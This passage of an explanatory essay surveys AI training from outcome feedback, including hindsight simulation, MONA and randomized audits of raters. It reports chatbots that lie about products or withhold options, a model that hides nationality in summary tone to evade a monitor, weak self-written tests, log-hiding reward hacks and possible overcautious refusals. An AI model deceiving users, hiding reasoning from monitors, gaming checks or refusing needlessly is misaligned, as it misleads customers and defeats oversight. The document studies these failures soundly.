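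With partial hindsight, the simulator shows the customer only how the product they bought turned out, while with oracle hindsight it also shows them information about the other products. Partial hindsight is a form of chosen-only feedback, but about products instead of responses.

It is less clear whether the simulated customers saw outcomes for both conversations they compared. The comparison prompt printed in the paper includes both conversations and a question about which shop's service was more satisfactory, but no outcomes, so it may be the prompt for the baseline. The paper says that customers see an outcome before giving feedback, and its theory assumes that they see one for each side of the comparison. So they most likely saw the result of one purchase from each shop. That would be full feedback about the two conversations, even if they learned nothing about the products they didn't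 buy.

### Why a flawed simulator can help

The theory starts with the value of everything that happens to the customer after the conversation:

U = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is how good the first step is for the customer, r₁ is how good the next step is, and so on. γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. U is the hindsight value of the steps once they have happened. The foresight value is the average U the customer expects, given what they believe after the conversation. The expected hindsight value is the average U under the simulator's probabilities.

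The television example has only one step. Buying a television with 8K resolution is worth 1, buying one without it −1, and buying nothing 0. Suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. A chatbot could tell the truth, or it could lie and leave the customer 95% sure that one of them does. A good simulator gives that television a 5% chance of having 8K resolution, and a poor one a 30% chance.

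| What the chatbot does | Customer's foresight value | Value from the good simulator | Value from the poor simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies, and the customer buys | 0.90 | −0.90 | −0.40 |
| Tells the truth, and the customer buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Immediate ratings reward the lie because the customer believes it. With either simulator, the ratings favor the truth, even though the poor simulator is wrong about the television 30% of the time. A more convincing lie could raise the customer's belief from 95% to 99%, but it wouldn't change the simulators' 5% or 30% as long as the conversation isn't in their prompts. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest leaving it out, so that training doesn't reward the chatbot for making the simulator's errors worse.

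This protection is limited because the chatbot still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator gave the television a 60% chance of having 8K resolution, the lie would be worth 0.20 and training would reward it. More generally, a chatbot can learn to steer customers toward whatever the simulator overrates. If a simulator of the online shop leaves out browsers that resend requests, patch A will stop the double charges in every simulation, so training would favor patches like A even if the assistant described them honestly.

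A simulation also has to stop somewhere. Liang and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can distort a comparison between two chatbots. If raters see the first n steps, the difference in value that they see is off by at most:

γⁿ × (best possible reward per step − worst possible reward per step) / (1 − γ)

Suppose each week after a merge is worth between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9, so that the largest possible total is 10. The error is at most 3.5 after 10 weeks of hindsight, 0.42 after 30 weeks, and about 0.05 after 50 weeks. With enough hindsight, a rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula will choose almost as if they had seen the whole future.

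This result covers only the error from stopping early. It assumes that the steps raters see are real or accurately simulated, so a longer simulation doesn't help if the simulator is wrong about browsers from the first week. It also assumes that raters score outcomes correctly, but people tend to read too much into a single lucky or unlucky result. Simulation can partly correct this because a developer can simulate the same patch a hundred times and show raters the average, whereas the shop's real month happens only once.

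### Results with AI raters

These results are for Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, after training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for the last step of RLHF. Satisfaction and true utility both run from −1 to 1, and true utility uses the values from the television example. If the customer also wants the lowest price, a suitable product's score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

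| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight, with Llama-3.1-70B as simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight, with the chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |

The score of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought a product without the required feature, since only those purchases score below zero. Yet their satisfaction was almost perfect.

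The positive scores are harder to interpret. A chatbot that talked every customer out of buying would score 0, so about 80% of the improvement from −0.71 to 0.18 could come from preventing bad purchases without helping anyone find a good product. But even a perfect chatbot would score below 1, because some shops have no suitable product and the best advice there is to buy nothing.

The best evidence that a flawed simulator can help comes from the test that used the chatbot's own model, Llama-2-7b, as the simulator. It simulated outcomes less accurately than the much larger model, but training still produced positive true utility. However, this test was fairly easy for a simulator. In the first version of their paper, Liang and colleagues describe the outcome as ground truth supplied by the system, and a product list is enough to show whether a television has 8K resolution. There is no such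 list for predicting whether a patch will stop double charges on a bad mobile connection.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, gave similar results. True utility was −0.51 with immediate ratings, 0.18 with partial hindsight and 0.23 with oracle hindsight.

Some of the effects carried over to other tasks. In one test, models had to say whether an answer to a question was made up. Llama-3-8b was right 57% of the time before training, 50% after training on immediate ratings and 58% after training on partial hindsight. Most of hindsight's advantage here came from avoiding the drop that immediate ratings caused. On a similar test with dialogues, partial hindsight raised accuracy from 58% to 62%.

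The July 2026 version by Liang and colleagues adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Both resemble shopping, since the user picks from a short list of options with known features. A more informative test would have the simulator predict something uncertain, such as the effects of a medical treatment or of a change to a large program.

### Results with people

Liang and colleagues also tested two chatbots based on Llama-3-8b with 200 paid participants in the United States. One chatbot had been trained on the AI rater's immediate ratings and the other on its ratings with partial hindsight. Each participant talked to one chatbot about one purchase. They received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about that feature or the price before deciding whether to buy.

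Participants immediately rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
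| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Participants rated the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome. Yet the first chatbot's hallucination rate, or how often it made false claims about products, was 80% across the scenarios, while the second's was 0%. A developer with only the immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

It was also reasonable for participants to lower their ratings after a bad outcome. In the outcome bias experiments, the physician had made the same decision with the same information whether or not the patient survived. Here, the chatbot usually had the facts about the product, so if the customer's television turned out to lack 8K resolution, that usually meant the chatbot had told the customer something false.

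The study had 200 participants but only ten scenarios, and the chatbots' answers were generated in advance. Its results are therefore fairly precise for those ten pairs of scripts but weaker evidence of how the chatbots would do in general. Participants also didn't spend their own money or need the products. Real customers may care about several features at once, and the researchers note that the same outcome can be worth different amounts to different people.

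A separate study checked whether the AI rater judged as people do. Thirty people compared the chatbots of two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the AI rater every time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten would happen about 5% of the time even if the true rate of agreement were only 74%.

Neither study tested whether the participants learned to judge better. The researchers assigned each person to a single task and didn't let them take part again. Seeing the outcome improved people's ratings of the chatbot they had just used, but we don't know whether it would have made them more suspicious of the next false claim, or of honest chatbots too.

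### The cheaper dishwasher

Partial hindsight can leave raters satisfied with advice that they would reject if they knew more. Liang and colleagues give an example in which a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but can't see the prices:

| Product | Price | Adjustable racks |
|---|---|---|
| A | $950 | Yes |
| B | $770 | Yes |
| C | $584 | Not specified |

The chatbot trained on partial hindsight told the customer that A was the only suitable product. The customer bought it, explaining that they had no information about B and C. A does have adjustable racks, so a customer who learns only about A has little reason to be dissatisfied. But B would have met the same requirement for $180 less. The purchase scores 770/950, or 0.81, instead of 1 on the researchers' scale.

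The paper describes the chatbot as withholding information, but the chatbot's claim that A was the only suitable product was also false. The researchers attribute the failure to the limits of partial hindsight, which provides no observations of the other products. They say partial hindsight might still encourage chatbots to hide or misstate prices. This is the closest known example of chosen-only feedback harming an AI system's training.

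This is only one example, and the paper doesn't establish how often such failures happen. True utility differed between partial and oracle hindsight by 0.06 with PPO and 0.05 with DPO. The reported spread around each average was about 0.03, so neither difference is convincing by itself, but both are in the expected direction.

The difference may be small because a product either has the required feature or lacks it. Suppose the engineer provisionally picks a patch, sees a perfect simulation of that patch alone, and switches to the other one if it fails. In a decisive pair, the other patch works whenever the first one fails, so the engineer always makes the right choice without seeing the second simulation.

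That stops being true when both patches work but one works better, because simulating only the chosen option can reveal that it is bad but not that the alternative is better. If patch A stops the double charges but slows checkout, and patch B stops them without slowing anything, simulating A alone gives the engineer no reason to switch. The same problem arises in the dishwasher example.

Partial hindsight could also make a chatbot too cautious. In the study with people, participants who bought nothing received no further information. If a chatbot wrongly tells a customer that nothing in the shop is suitable, and the customer buys nothing, the customer never learns of the mistake. Training on ratings from such customers could therefore reward unnecessary refusals, much as Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

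### Simulated users since RLHS

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison between immediate and hindsight ratings. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) supports the diagnosis but doesn't separately test the remedy. It measures how indifferent language models are to the truth of what they write, using marketplace scenarios, political questions and 2,400 new scenarios involving 100 AI assistants. RLHF made the models significantly more indifferent.

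More recently, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) improved the simulated users by training them on records of real conversations. After each message from the assistant, the simulator produces a private reaction and a rating as well as a reply. Assistants trained on these ratings did about as well as those trained on an external AI judge's ratings, with less than half the compute. But the ratings are still immediate, so a simulator that reproduced real customers' reactions perfectly could rate a false claim about 8K resolution as highly as they would.

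A simulated user can also react to responses that no real user saw. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), an assistant writes several drafts, predicts how the user would reply to each, and shows only one. The researchers ask a simulated user how it would have replied to the discarded drafts, and train the assistant's predictions on those answers. In effect, the assistant gets full feedback on its drafts, but this feedback consists only of replies, so it wouldn't reveal that a draft the user liked had led to a bad purchase.

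Simulators need checking too. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) presents a method that generates a description of a real user and has several language models act as that user. An AI judge identifies how the simulated conversations differ from the real one, and the method revises the description over several rounds. Using several models makes the description less likely to fit only one model's quirks.

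But a real conversation contains the user's replies only to the responses they received. If the engineer never saw a third patch, there is no real reaction to compare with the simulated one. Simulators of software have the same problem. The shop can compare simulated and actual results only for patches it merged, and the simulator may be less accurate for patches that engineers reject. If all merged patches change only browser code, a simulator could match every actual result and still be wrong about server patches.

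### When good outcomes are a bad reward

RLHS assumes that good outcomes are a better training target than good first impressions. But AI systems sometimes learn to produce outcomes that score well in ways nobody wanted, which is called reward hacking.

Suppose the shop counts double charges from a log, and an assistant writes a patch that hides the second charge from that log. A month later, the log shows no double charges. A simulation based on the log gives the same result, so a rater who sees only the outcome will prefer this patch. An engineer who reads the code first may notice that it hides the charge and reject it.

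| What the assistant does | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claims that a television has 8K resolution | High, if the rater believes it | Low |
| Hides double charges from the log | Low, if the rater understands the code | High |

Some researchers therefore prefer process supervision, which rewards each step of an AI system's work instead of only the final result. A rater might approve a line of a proof because it follows from the previous line, without waiting to see whether the proof succeeds. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) argue that developers shouldn't use outcomes even to set the rewards for steps.

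Their method is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an early step for everything that follows from it. MONA rewards the step only for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be:

ordinary reward for a step = immediate reward + later rewards

MONA reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's forecast

The overseer still thinks about the future, so the system can learn long plans. But the system has no incentive to learn a plan whose early steps look useless or harmful to the overseer, even if the plan would earn a high reward in the end.

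Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this on a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash that handled loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

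With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. For example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It then used this tone to score higher than it could have without using nationality. With MONA, the model scored about as well as it could without that information, and changing the nationality on an application made little difference.

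The monitor may not have caused the hiding. In one run, the team accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the model still hid nationality. The team thinks the model was inclined not to mention it before training. Even so, the experiment shows that rewarding the final result can encourage a hidden way of achieving it.

In a coding task, the model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it wrote tests that were correct but too simple, and programs that passed them easily. These programs earned a high reward but did worse than the MONA model's programs on a better set of tests. This gives engineers a reason not to judge patches by tests that the same assistant wrote.

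The experiment most relevant to RLHS used simulated outcomes. The researchers gave the rewritten loan application to a frozen copy of the model, which no longer learned, instead of asking an overseer to judge it. The copy decided on the loan, and they used the result as the approval score. The model being trained again learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, because the frozen copy responded to that tone.

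In RLHS, a chatbot could also influence its score through the simulated customer, who reads the conversation and acts on it even if the simulator has no access to it. The chatbot could learn to nudge customers toward purchases that score well for reasons the researchers didn't intend. This matters little if the score captures everything customers want, but that is a strong assumption outside a simple shopping task.

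Farquhar and colleagues arrange possible approval methods roughly from safest to least safe:

| How the overseer scores a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects good steps that the overseer couldn't build on |
| Predicts whether it would help the AI system finish the task | Misses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may count on reward hacking to succeed |
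| Finishes the task in a simulator | The step may nudge the overseer into completing a reward hack |
| Has the AI system finish the task in a simulator | Mostly recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Waits for the real outcome | Fully recreates ordinary reinforcement learning |

RLHS is closest to the methods that finish the task in a simulator, with a simulated customer in place of the overseer. The researchers see RLHS as a remedy for sycophancy, in which a single response wins approval by pleasing the user. They consider foresight feedback combined with other safeguards a safer approach for future systems with superhuman abilities.

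But MONA by itself doesn't prevent a convincing lie from being rewarded. If the overseer believes that the television has 8K resolution, the chatbot gets its reward immediately. In a conversation with only one response, there are no later rewards to leave out, so MONA would be the same as training on immediate ratings unless the overseer could check the claim. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method doesn't solve sycophancy. They also acknowledge that it may prevent an AI system from learning good strategies that people don't understand, and in early 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time.

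The choice between the methods depends on which mistake is more likely. Hindsight is probably better when raters are easily fooled but the result is easy to measure, as with the televisions. Foresight is probably better when raters can understand the work but the measurement leaves out something important. Code often has both problems, since an engineer can misjudge a patch and a failure can be missing from the log.

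### Using outcomes to train the rater

A developer could try to get the benefits of both by using outcomes to train only the raters. Suppose the engineer compares 100 pairs of patches in January and then studies simulated results for all of them. In February, the engineer compares new pairs without seeing any results, and the developer trains the assistant on only the February ratings. Those ratings aren't based on the patches' own results, but the engineer's forecasts may be better after studying the January results.

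This plan makes reward hacking harder, but not impossible. If January's simulations relied on the log, the engineer may have learned that patches affecting the log tend to succeed, and might approve such patches in February without understanding why they work. An engineer who has to explain how each patch stops the double charges is less likely to make this mistake than one who only learns which kinds of patch get good results.

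Frequent updates would also weaken the separation between outcomes and rewards. If the engineer studied new results every evening and rated more patches every morning, the assistant's earlier outcomes would soon influence its later rewards. Many reinforcement learning algorithms already have a component that learns to predict future rewards from past outcomes. A rater who learned quickly and accepted every measured result would function in much the same way.

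*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) begins to study this problem by reproducing one of the original MONA experiments, a simple game in which a system should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the box in the hole, but the system can earn a larger reward by blocking the camera and pushing in two boxes. The paper adds approval scores learned by a model, and warns that MONA's protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. The game is far simpler than judging a patch, so it can't show how much outcome training would be safe for human or AI judges.

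The PPO version of RLHS may already use part of this plan. Its reward model learns from hindsight comparisons, then scores new conversations. If its input for scoring is only the conversation and the product list, as seems likely, it has learned to predict hindsight ratings. The improvement from −0.71 to 0.18 would then be indirect evidence that an AI rater can learn better foresight from simulated consequences. But Liang and colleagues evaluated the chatbot, so we don't know how often the reward model picked the better of two new conversations or how well calibrated it was.

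A simulator also has to be more accurate to teach a rater than to remove a chatbot's incentive to lie. The poor television simulator removed that incentive, but a customer who trusted it would wrongly conclude that 30% of such televisions had 8K resolution.

Suppose browser patches really work 60% of the time and server patches 70%. In a simulator, though, when a browser patch is paired with a server patch and only one works, it is the browser patch 70% of the time. If the engineer trusts the simulator, 100 simulated pairs give them good reason to think browser patches are better. They may then choose the browser patch every time and be 70% sure of each choice, but be right in only 39% of real pairs where only one patch works. Another thousand simulations would make them more confident in the wrong conclusion.

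An experiment comparing raters who see no outcomes, one outcome or both could also test simulated feedback, as long as the researchers scored the raters' final choices against real outcomes. If the simulator were only partly accurate, the researchers could tell whether raters learned from its correct predictions, copied its mistakes, or only became more confident.

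## How would a randomized audit of rejected responses work?

To find out what rejected responses would have done, somebody has to use some of them. In a randomized audit, these are picked at random. The engineer compares patches A and B and prefers A. Then, for a random one in ten pairs, say, the shop also uses B to see what it does.

### Two designs

In a paired audit, the shop runs both patches. It could install each patch in a separate copy of its software and send both copies the same recorded orders. The copies would run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where failures harm nobody. For work that can't be done in a sandbox, separate teams could each carry out one response. The shop then knows which pairs are decisive, so it can measure choice accuracy directly.

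In a swap audit, the shop runs only one patch from each pair, in its live software, and chance sometimes makes it the rejected one. Nobody sees both results for the same pair, but the shop can compare how often chosen and rejected patches succeed:

difference in success rates = decisive share × (2 × choice accuracy − 1)

Suppose again that 80% of patches work and that the two patches in a pair succeed or fail independently. If the engineer has a choice accuracy of 60%, the chosen patches succeed 83.2% of the time and the rejected ones 76.8%, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. If the engineer guesses, both succeed 80% of the time.

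A swap audit also reveals the base rate, which is the average of the two success rates, but not the share of pairs that are decisive. The same 6.4-point difference could come from an engineer who is right on 60% of decisive pairs when 32% of pairs are decisive, or on 70% when 16% are. Since a fifth of patches fail and every decisive pair contains one failure, at most 40% of pairs can be decisive, so the engineer's accuracy must be at least 58%. The shop therefore learns how much the engineer's choices help, but only a range for their accuracy.

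### Chance, blinding and confidence

The engineer shouldn't decide which pairs to audit. Suppose they feel sure about half of the decisive pairs and are right on 70% of those, and are right on 50% of the other half. If they submit only the pairs they felt unsure about, the audit will show 50% accuracy when the real figure is 60%.

Trying the rejected patch only after the merged one has failed is even more misleading. In every decisive pair the shop finds this way, the rejected patch is the one that works, so the engineer seems to be wrong every time.

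Pairs don't all need the same chance of being audited. The shop could randomly audit half of the pairs the engineer was unsure about and a tenth of the others, as long as it records these probabilities. When analyzing the results, it would count each audited pair from the first group as two pairs and each from the second as ten. The shop should select pairs for audit after the engineer has chosen a response, because the engineer might take more care over a pair they expect somebody to check.

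Whoever installs, tests or repairs a patch shouldn't know which one the engineer preferred. A colleague who knows that A is the favorite might fix a small bug in A but let B fail because of the same bug, much as the waiter gave better service to the customers he expected to tip well. Whoever judges whether a patch succeeded shouldn't know the preference either, and the shop should define success before anyone runs either patch.

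As a guard against hindsight bias, the engineer should also record before the draw how sure they are of having picked the right patch.

### How many pairs an audit needs

Suppose the shop wants to tell an engineer with a choice accuracy of 60% from one who guesses. It accepts a 5% risk of concluding that a guesser isn't guessing, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting the better engineer. The standard formula gives:

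decisive pairs needed = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

With a base rate of 80% and independent patches, 32% of pairs are decisive, so the shop needs about 606 paired audits. For a swap audit, the formula compares the two success rates:

cases needed in each arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.832 × 0.168 + 0.768 × 0.232) / (0.832 − 0.768)² ≈ 609

The shop uses the chosen patch for pairs in one arm and the rejected patch for pairs in the other. The two designs require almost the same number of patch runs, 1,212 and 1,218, but the swap audit uses twice as many pairs. A shop with plenty of pairs can make fewer swaps. If it swaps one patch in ten, it needs about 371 swaps instead of 609, but about 3,700 merges in total.

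The numbers rise quickly when decisive pairs are rare:

| Base rate | Outcomes within a pair | Decisive share | Paired audits | Swap audit, cases per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | Independent | 32% | 606 | 609 |
| 80% | Correlation of 0.5 | 16% | 1,210 | 2,450 |
| 99% | Independent | 2% | 9,800 | 9,900 |
| 99.9% | Independent | 0.2% | 97,000 | 98,000 |

The paired audit has a clear advantage when outcomes are correlated because it compares two patches for the same bug. In a swap audit, one arm may happen to get more of the hard bugs. The last two rows are the realistic ones for rare harms, such as a patch that leaks customers' data. An audit of a few hundred pairs would provide almost no evidence about whether raters can spot such harms.

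Delayed harms have a similar effect. Suppose the shop stops watching after a month, and only half of the bad patches have failed by then. Only 18% of pairs now look decisive, instead of 32%. Some of those pairs contain two bad patches, one of which hasn't failed yet, so the engineer's apparent accuracy falls from 60% to 59%. Together, these changes raise the number of paired audits needed from 606 to about 1,370.

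An audit of 606 pairs is also too small to grade individuals. If 20 engineers share it, each has only about ten decisive pairs. To detect a rise in the raters' accuracy as a group from 60% to 70%, the shop would need about 1,100 paired audits before the training and another 1,100 after it.

### Returning the results to raters

It would be tempting to show the engineer each rejected patch that turned out to work. But outcome bias and choice-confirmation bias could distort what the engineer learns from single cases, so totals are a better form of feedback. Here is what a group of engineers might receive after an audit with 194 decisive pairs:

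| Stated confidence | Decisive pairs | Right choices | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 55% | 60 | 31 | 52% |
| About 70% | 80 | 48 | 60% |
| About 90% | 54 | 37 | 69% |
| All (average 71%) | 194 | 116 | 60% |

The engineers choose better than chance and are right more often when they feel more sure. But they are overconfident by about 11 points on average and about 21 points when they feel most sure. Chance typically moves each of the first three shares by about six points, so the gap in the first row means little, but the gap in the third row is hard to explain by chance.

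This table could improve the engineers' calibration, but it doesn't show them how to choose better. For that, the shop could break the results down by features of the patches. For example, it could count how often the server patch won in decisive pairs that contained one patch of each kind. Each breakdown uses fewer pairs, so the shop should decide in advance which few features to examine. If it examines 20, it can expect about one to seem important by chance.

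Nobody seems to have tested whether this kind of report makes preference raters more accurate. The summaries helped Esponda's participants, which is encouraging, but those participants were estimating one probability, while engineers have to apply what they learn to new bugs.

### Carrying out research ideas regardless of their scores

The closest study to such an audit is *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), which tested what happened when researchers carried out ideas from an earlier study, where experts had scored a language model's research ideas higher than people's. Each of 43 researchers named topics they were willing to work on, then received a random idea on one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. They had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and couldn't substantially change the proposed method. Other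 experts, who also didn't know where the ideas had come from, then reviewed the papers and code.

These are the average overall scores, on a scale from 1 to 10:

| Source of the idea | Ideas | Score before | Score after | Change | Correlation between the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 24 | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 | −0.09 |
| People | 19 | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 | 0.16 |

After execution, the model's ideas lost their lead and the human ideas scored higher on average, but with so few projects this difference could be chance. The model's ideas dropped 1.35 points more than the human ideas did, which is much harder to attribute to chance (p = 0.004).

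Random assignment matters because the best scores are usually due partly to luck. If the researchers had carried out only the ideas with the best scores, those scores would probably have fallen even if the first reviewers were good judges.

The early scores barely predicted the later ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the early scores ranked the ideas perfectly, and 0 that they were useless. But with only 24 model ideas and 19 human ideas, the estimates are very uncertain. The 95% intervals run from about −0.48 to 0.32 for the model's ideas and from −0.32 to 0.57 for the human ones, so the early scores could still have been moderately useful. On excitement, the model's ideas with higher early scores tended to do worse later, with a correlation of −0.32.

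Si and colleagues also compared the reviewers' comments. Many of the first reviewers had assumed the method would work, or made their praise conditional on good results. Once the results existed, reviewers noticed weak baselines, high computing costs and methods that didn't beat simple alternatives. Some of the early scores were therefore not really forecasts of success. An audit can avoid this ambiguity by asking raters which response will succeed and how sure they are.

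The study didn't measure raters' skill. Reviewers scored ideas separately instead of choosing between two, so there were no rejected responses. The later scores were also opinions about a paper, not consequences in the world. Some reviewers took part in both rounds, but the researchers didn't test whether seeing results improved anyone's judgment of new ideas. An audit of raters would have one person compare two ideas on the same topic, state their confidence, and learn the totals after separate teams had carried out both.

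Sixty-six researchers started the study, and 23 dropped out. Si and colleagues report that only one dropped out because of the idea, which was too vague to carry out. Auditors should count dropouts like that as failures, or the worst responses will disappear from the results.

The remaining researchers spent 103 hours on average and were paid $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or about $2,660 per idea. At that rate, the 1,212 executions in a paired audit would cost over $3 million, not counting reviews and computing.

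It is hard to tell which judgments were mistakes unless someone tries both options. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), a judge compared two texts for each of 26 research ideas, the version researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. The judge preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. These choices may be errors, since the original versions had held up in experiments. But nobody has tried the rewrites, so some of them might have worked better.

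### Lenders that approved rejected applicants

Lenders have run experiments of this kind on applicants they would normally reject. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) describes a South African company that made small four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%. Its managers suspected that branch staff were too strict.

Loan officers at eight branches assessed over 3,000 new applicants. They approved about 1,700, rejected 705 as clearly unsuitable, and put another 787 in a marginal group that they would normally have rejected too. A computer then picked 325 of the marginal applicants at random for the officers to approve. Marginal applicants with better credit scores had a 50% chance of being picked, and the others had a 25% chance.

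| | Marginal applicants | Applicants approved normally |
|---|---|---|
| Loans | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full | 71.5% | 76.4% |

The officers' judgment probably had some value, but less than their decisions implied. The marginal loans still made a profit, which the researchers conservatively put at about $32 each, so the company had been rejecting profitable loans.

The experiment also shows how easily people can undermine a random draw. The officers' pay depended partly on repayment, and they lent to only 172 of the 325 applicants the computer had picked. They presumably chose the ones they trusted most, so the 71.5% may be too optimistic for the marginal group as a whole. An engineer who can veto swaps would create the same problem. The 705 clear rejections, nearly half of the total, had no chance of a loan, so the experiment couldn't test whether the officers were right to reject them.

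A later paper, *Microcredit in Theory and Practice Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation*, describes a lender near Manila that sorted applicants with a statistical model and gave the marginal ones a preset probability of approval.

Exploring can cost a lender much more when it excludes nobody. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, which made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 66% of these loans, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo approved normally. The random group therefore contained about 530 more bad loans than the same number of normally approved loans would have.

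In return, Monedo got a fair test of its scoring models, which could look much better than they were when tested only on previously accepted applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues also used the data to test ways of filling in the missing outcomes. Of the loans that a model trained only on accepted applicants would have approved, 24% went bad. Labeling every rejected applicant as a bad risk, much as people do under constructivist coding, raised this to 31%, the worst result of the ten methods. The best method, which the researchers designed themselves, guessed outcomes only for carefully selected rejected applicants and lowered the rate to 22%. Careful guesses therefore helped a little, but the researchers needed real outcomes to find out which methods were careful enough.

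### How much to explore

An audit that runs only once can miss later changes, such as a better assistant or a more careless engineer. But every trial of a response that looks worse risks a worse result, so the shop has to decide how many trials are worthwhile.

Computer scientists study this trade-off in a problem called apple tasting, which Helmbold, Littlestone and Long introduced in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) and developed further in *Apple Tasting* (2000). A learner looks at apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good.

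Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in a later paper also called *Apple Tasting*, restate the main result. Take a learning method that would taste at most M₊ rotten apples and discard at most M₋ good ones if it saw the true state of every apple. Helmbold and colleagues showed how to convert it into a method that learns only from the apples it tastes. Over T apples, its expected number of mistakes is at most:

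M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

The second term could come from a learner that tastes a small random share ε of the apples it would otherwise discard. The learner then tastes up to εT rotten apples unnecessarily. Discovering each of the M₋ errors also takes about 1/ε wrongly discarded apples on average. The sum εT + M₋/ε is smallest when ε = √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

If M₊ is 10 and M₋ is 4, a learner that sees the outcome for every apple makes at most 14 mistakes. A learner that sees outcomes only for the apples it tastes should taste 2% of its rejections if there are 10,000 apples, and can expect at most 410 mistakes, or 4.1%. With a million apples, it should taste only 0.2% of its rejections, and can expect at most 4,010 mistakes, or 0.4%. So the learner should keep exploring, but at a lower rate the more apples it expects to see.

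Some tasks need much less exploration than others. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of patches. If exactly one kind fails, an engineer who merges everything makes a single mistake and then avoids that kind. If exactly one kind works, almost every merge fails, but the engineer learns nothing without merging. Raman and colleagues prove that when a perfect rule exists, the unavoidable number of mistakes over T decisions either stays below a constant, grows with √T, or grows in proportion to T, in which case learning fails. When the outcomes are noisy, the number of extra mistakes compared with the best available rule grows roughly with √T for every learnable task.

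This kind of learning doesn't require randomness. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* presents a method that chooses which apples to taste without it, and proves that the method works for every learnable task that has a perfect rule. An audit still needs randomness because it has to measure a rater fairly as well as find a good rule.

How long to continue the audit also depends on how much later results count. In *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, Wei (2020) considers a single kind of case with an unknown success rate, where accepting is worthwhile only if that rate is above some threshold. If later results count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and permanently stops accepting after enough bad results. If all results count equally forever, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting.

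Suppose server patches must work 80% of the time to be worth merging, and the engineer thinks they work either 95% or 55% of the time, with equal probability. The average is 75%, so the next server patch is not quite worth merging by itself. But merging it may help reveal that server patches work 95% of the time, which would beat the threshold by 15 points on every future merge. A shop that expects thousands more bugs should probably try some server patches, while one that is about to close shouldn't. The hot stove effect isn't always a sign of bad reasoning, because a shop can sensibly stop exploring and still be wrong about server patches forever.

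### One random probe compared with full feedback

*Where Should Learning Live?* (Kim, Park and colleagues, November 2026) suggests that a modest audit can provide much of the benefit of full feedback. The paper analyzes a system that repeatedly picks one of several configurations for an AI agent, each with a prompt and a set of model parameters. Code from one task can remain in the agent's workspace and affect the next few. The paper measures regret, defined here as the number of extra failures compared with using the best single configuration from the start.

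With full counterfactual feedback, the system learns after every task how each configuration would have done if it had been in use all along. With probes, it learns this about only one configuration per task, picked at random and tested separately from the live work. With deployment-only feedback, it learns only what happened on the live task. For T tasks and K configurations that the system initially treats alike, the limits on expected regret with full feedback and with probes are approximately:

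full feedback: 2√(ln K × (T/8 + mT))

one probe per task: 2√(ln K × (KT/2 + mT))

Here m is the number of tasks for which an earlier choice can still affect the results. With deployment-only feedback, the limit grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T as long as m is above zero. The difference is large for two configurations whose effects last for four tasks:

| Feedback | Limit for 10,000 tasks | Limit for 1,000,000 tasks |
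|---|---|---|
| Full counterfactual | 340 extra failures | 3,400 extra failures |
| One probe per task | 370 | 3,700 |
| Deployment only | 2,000 | 42,000 |

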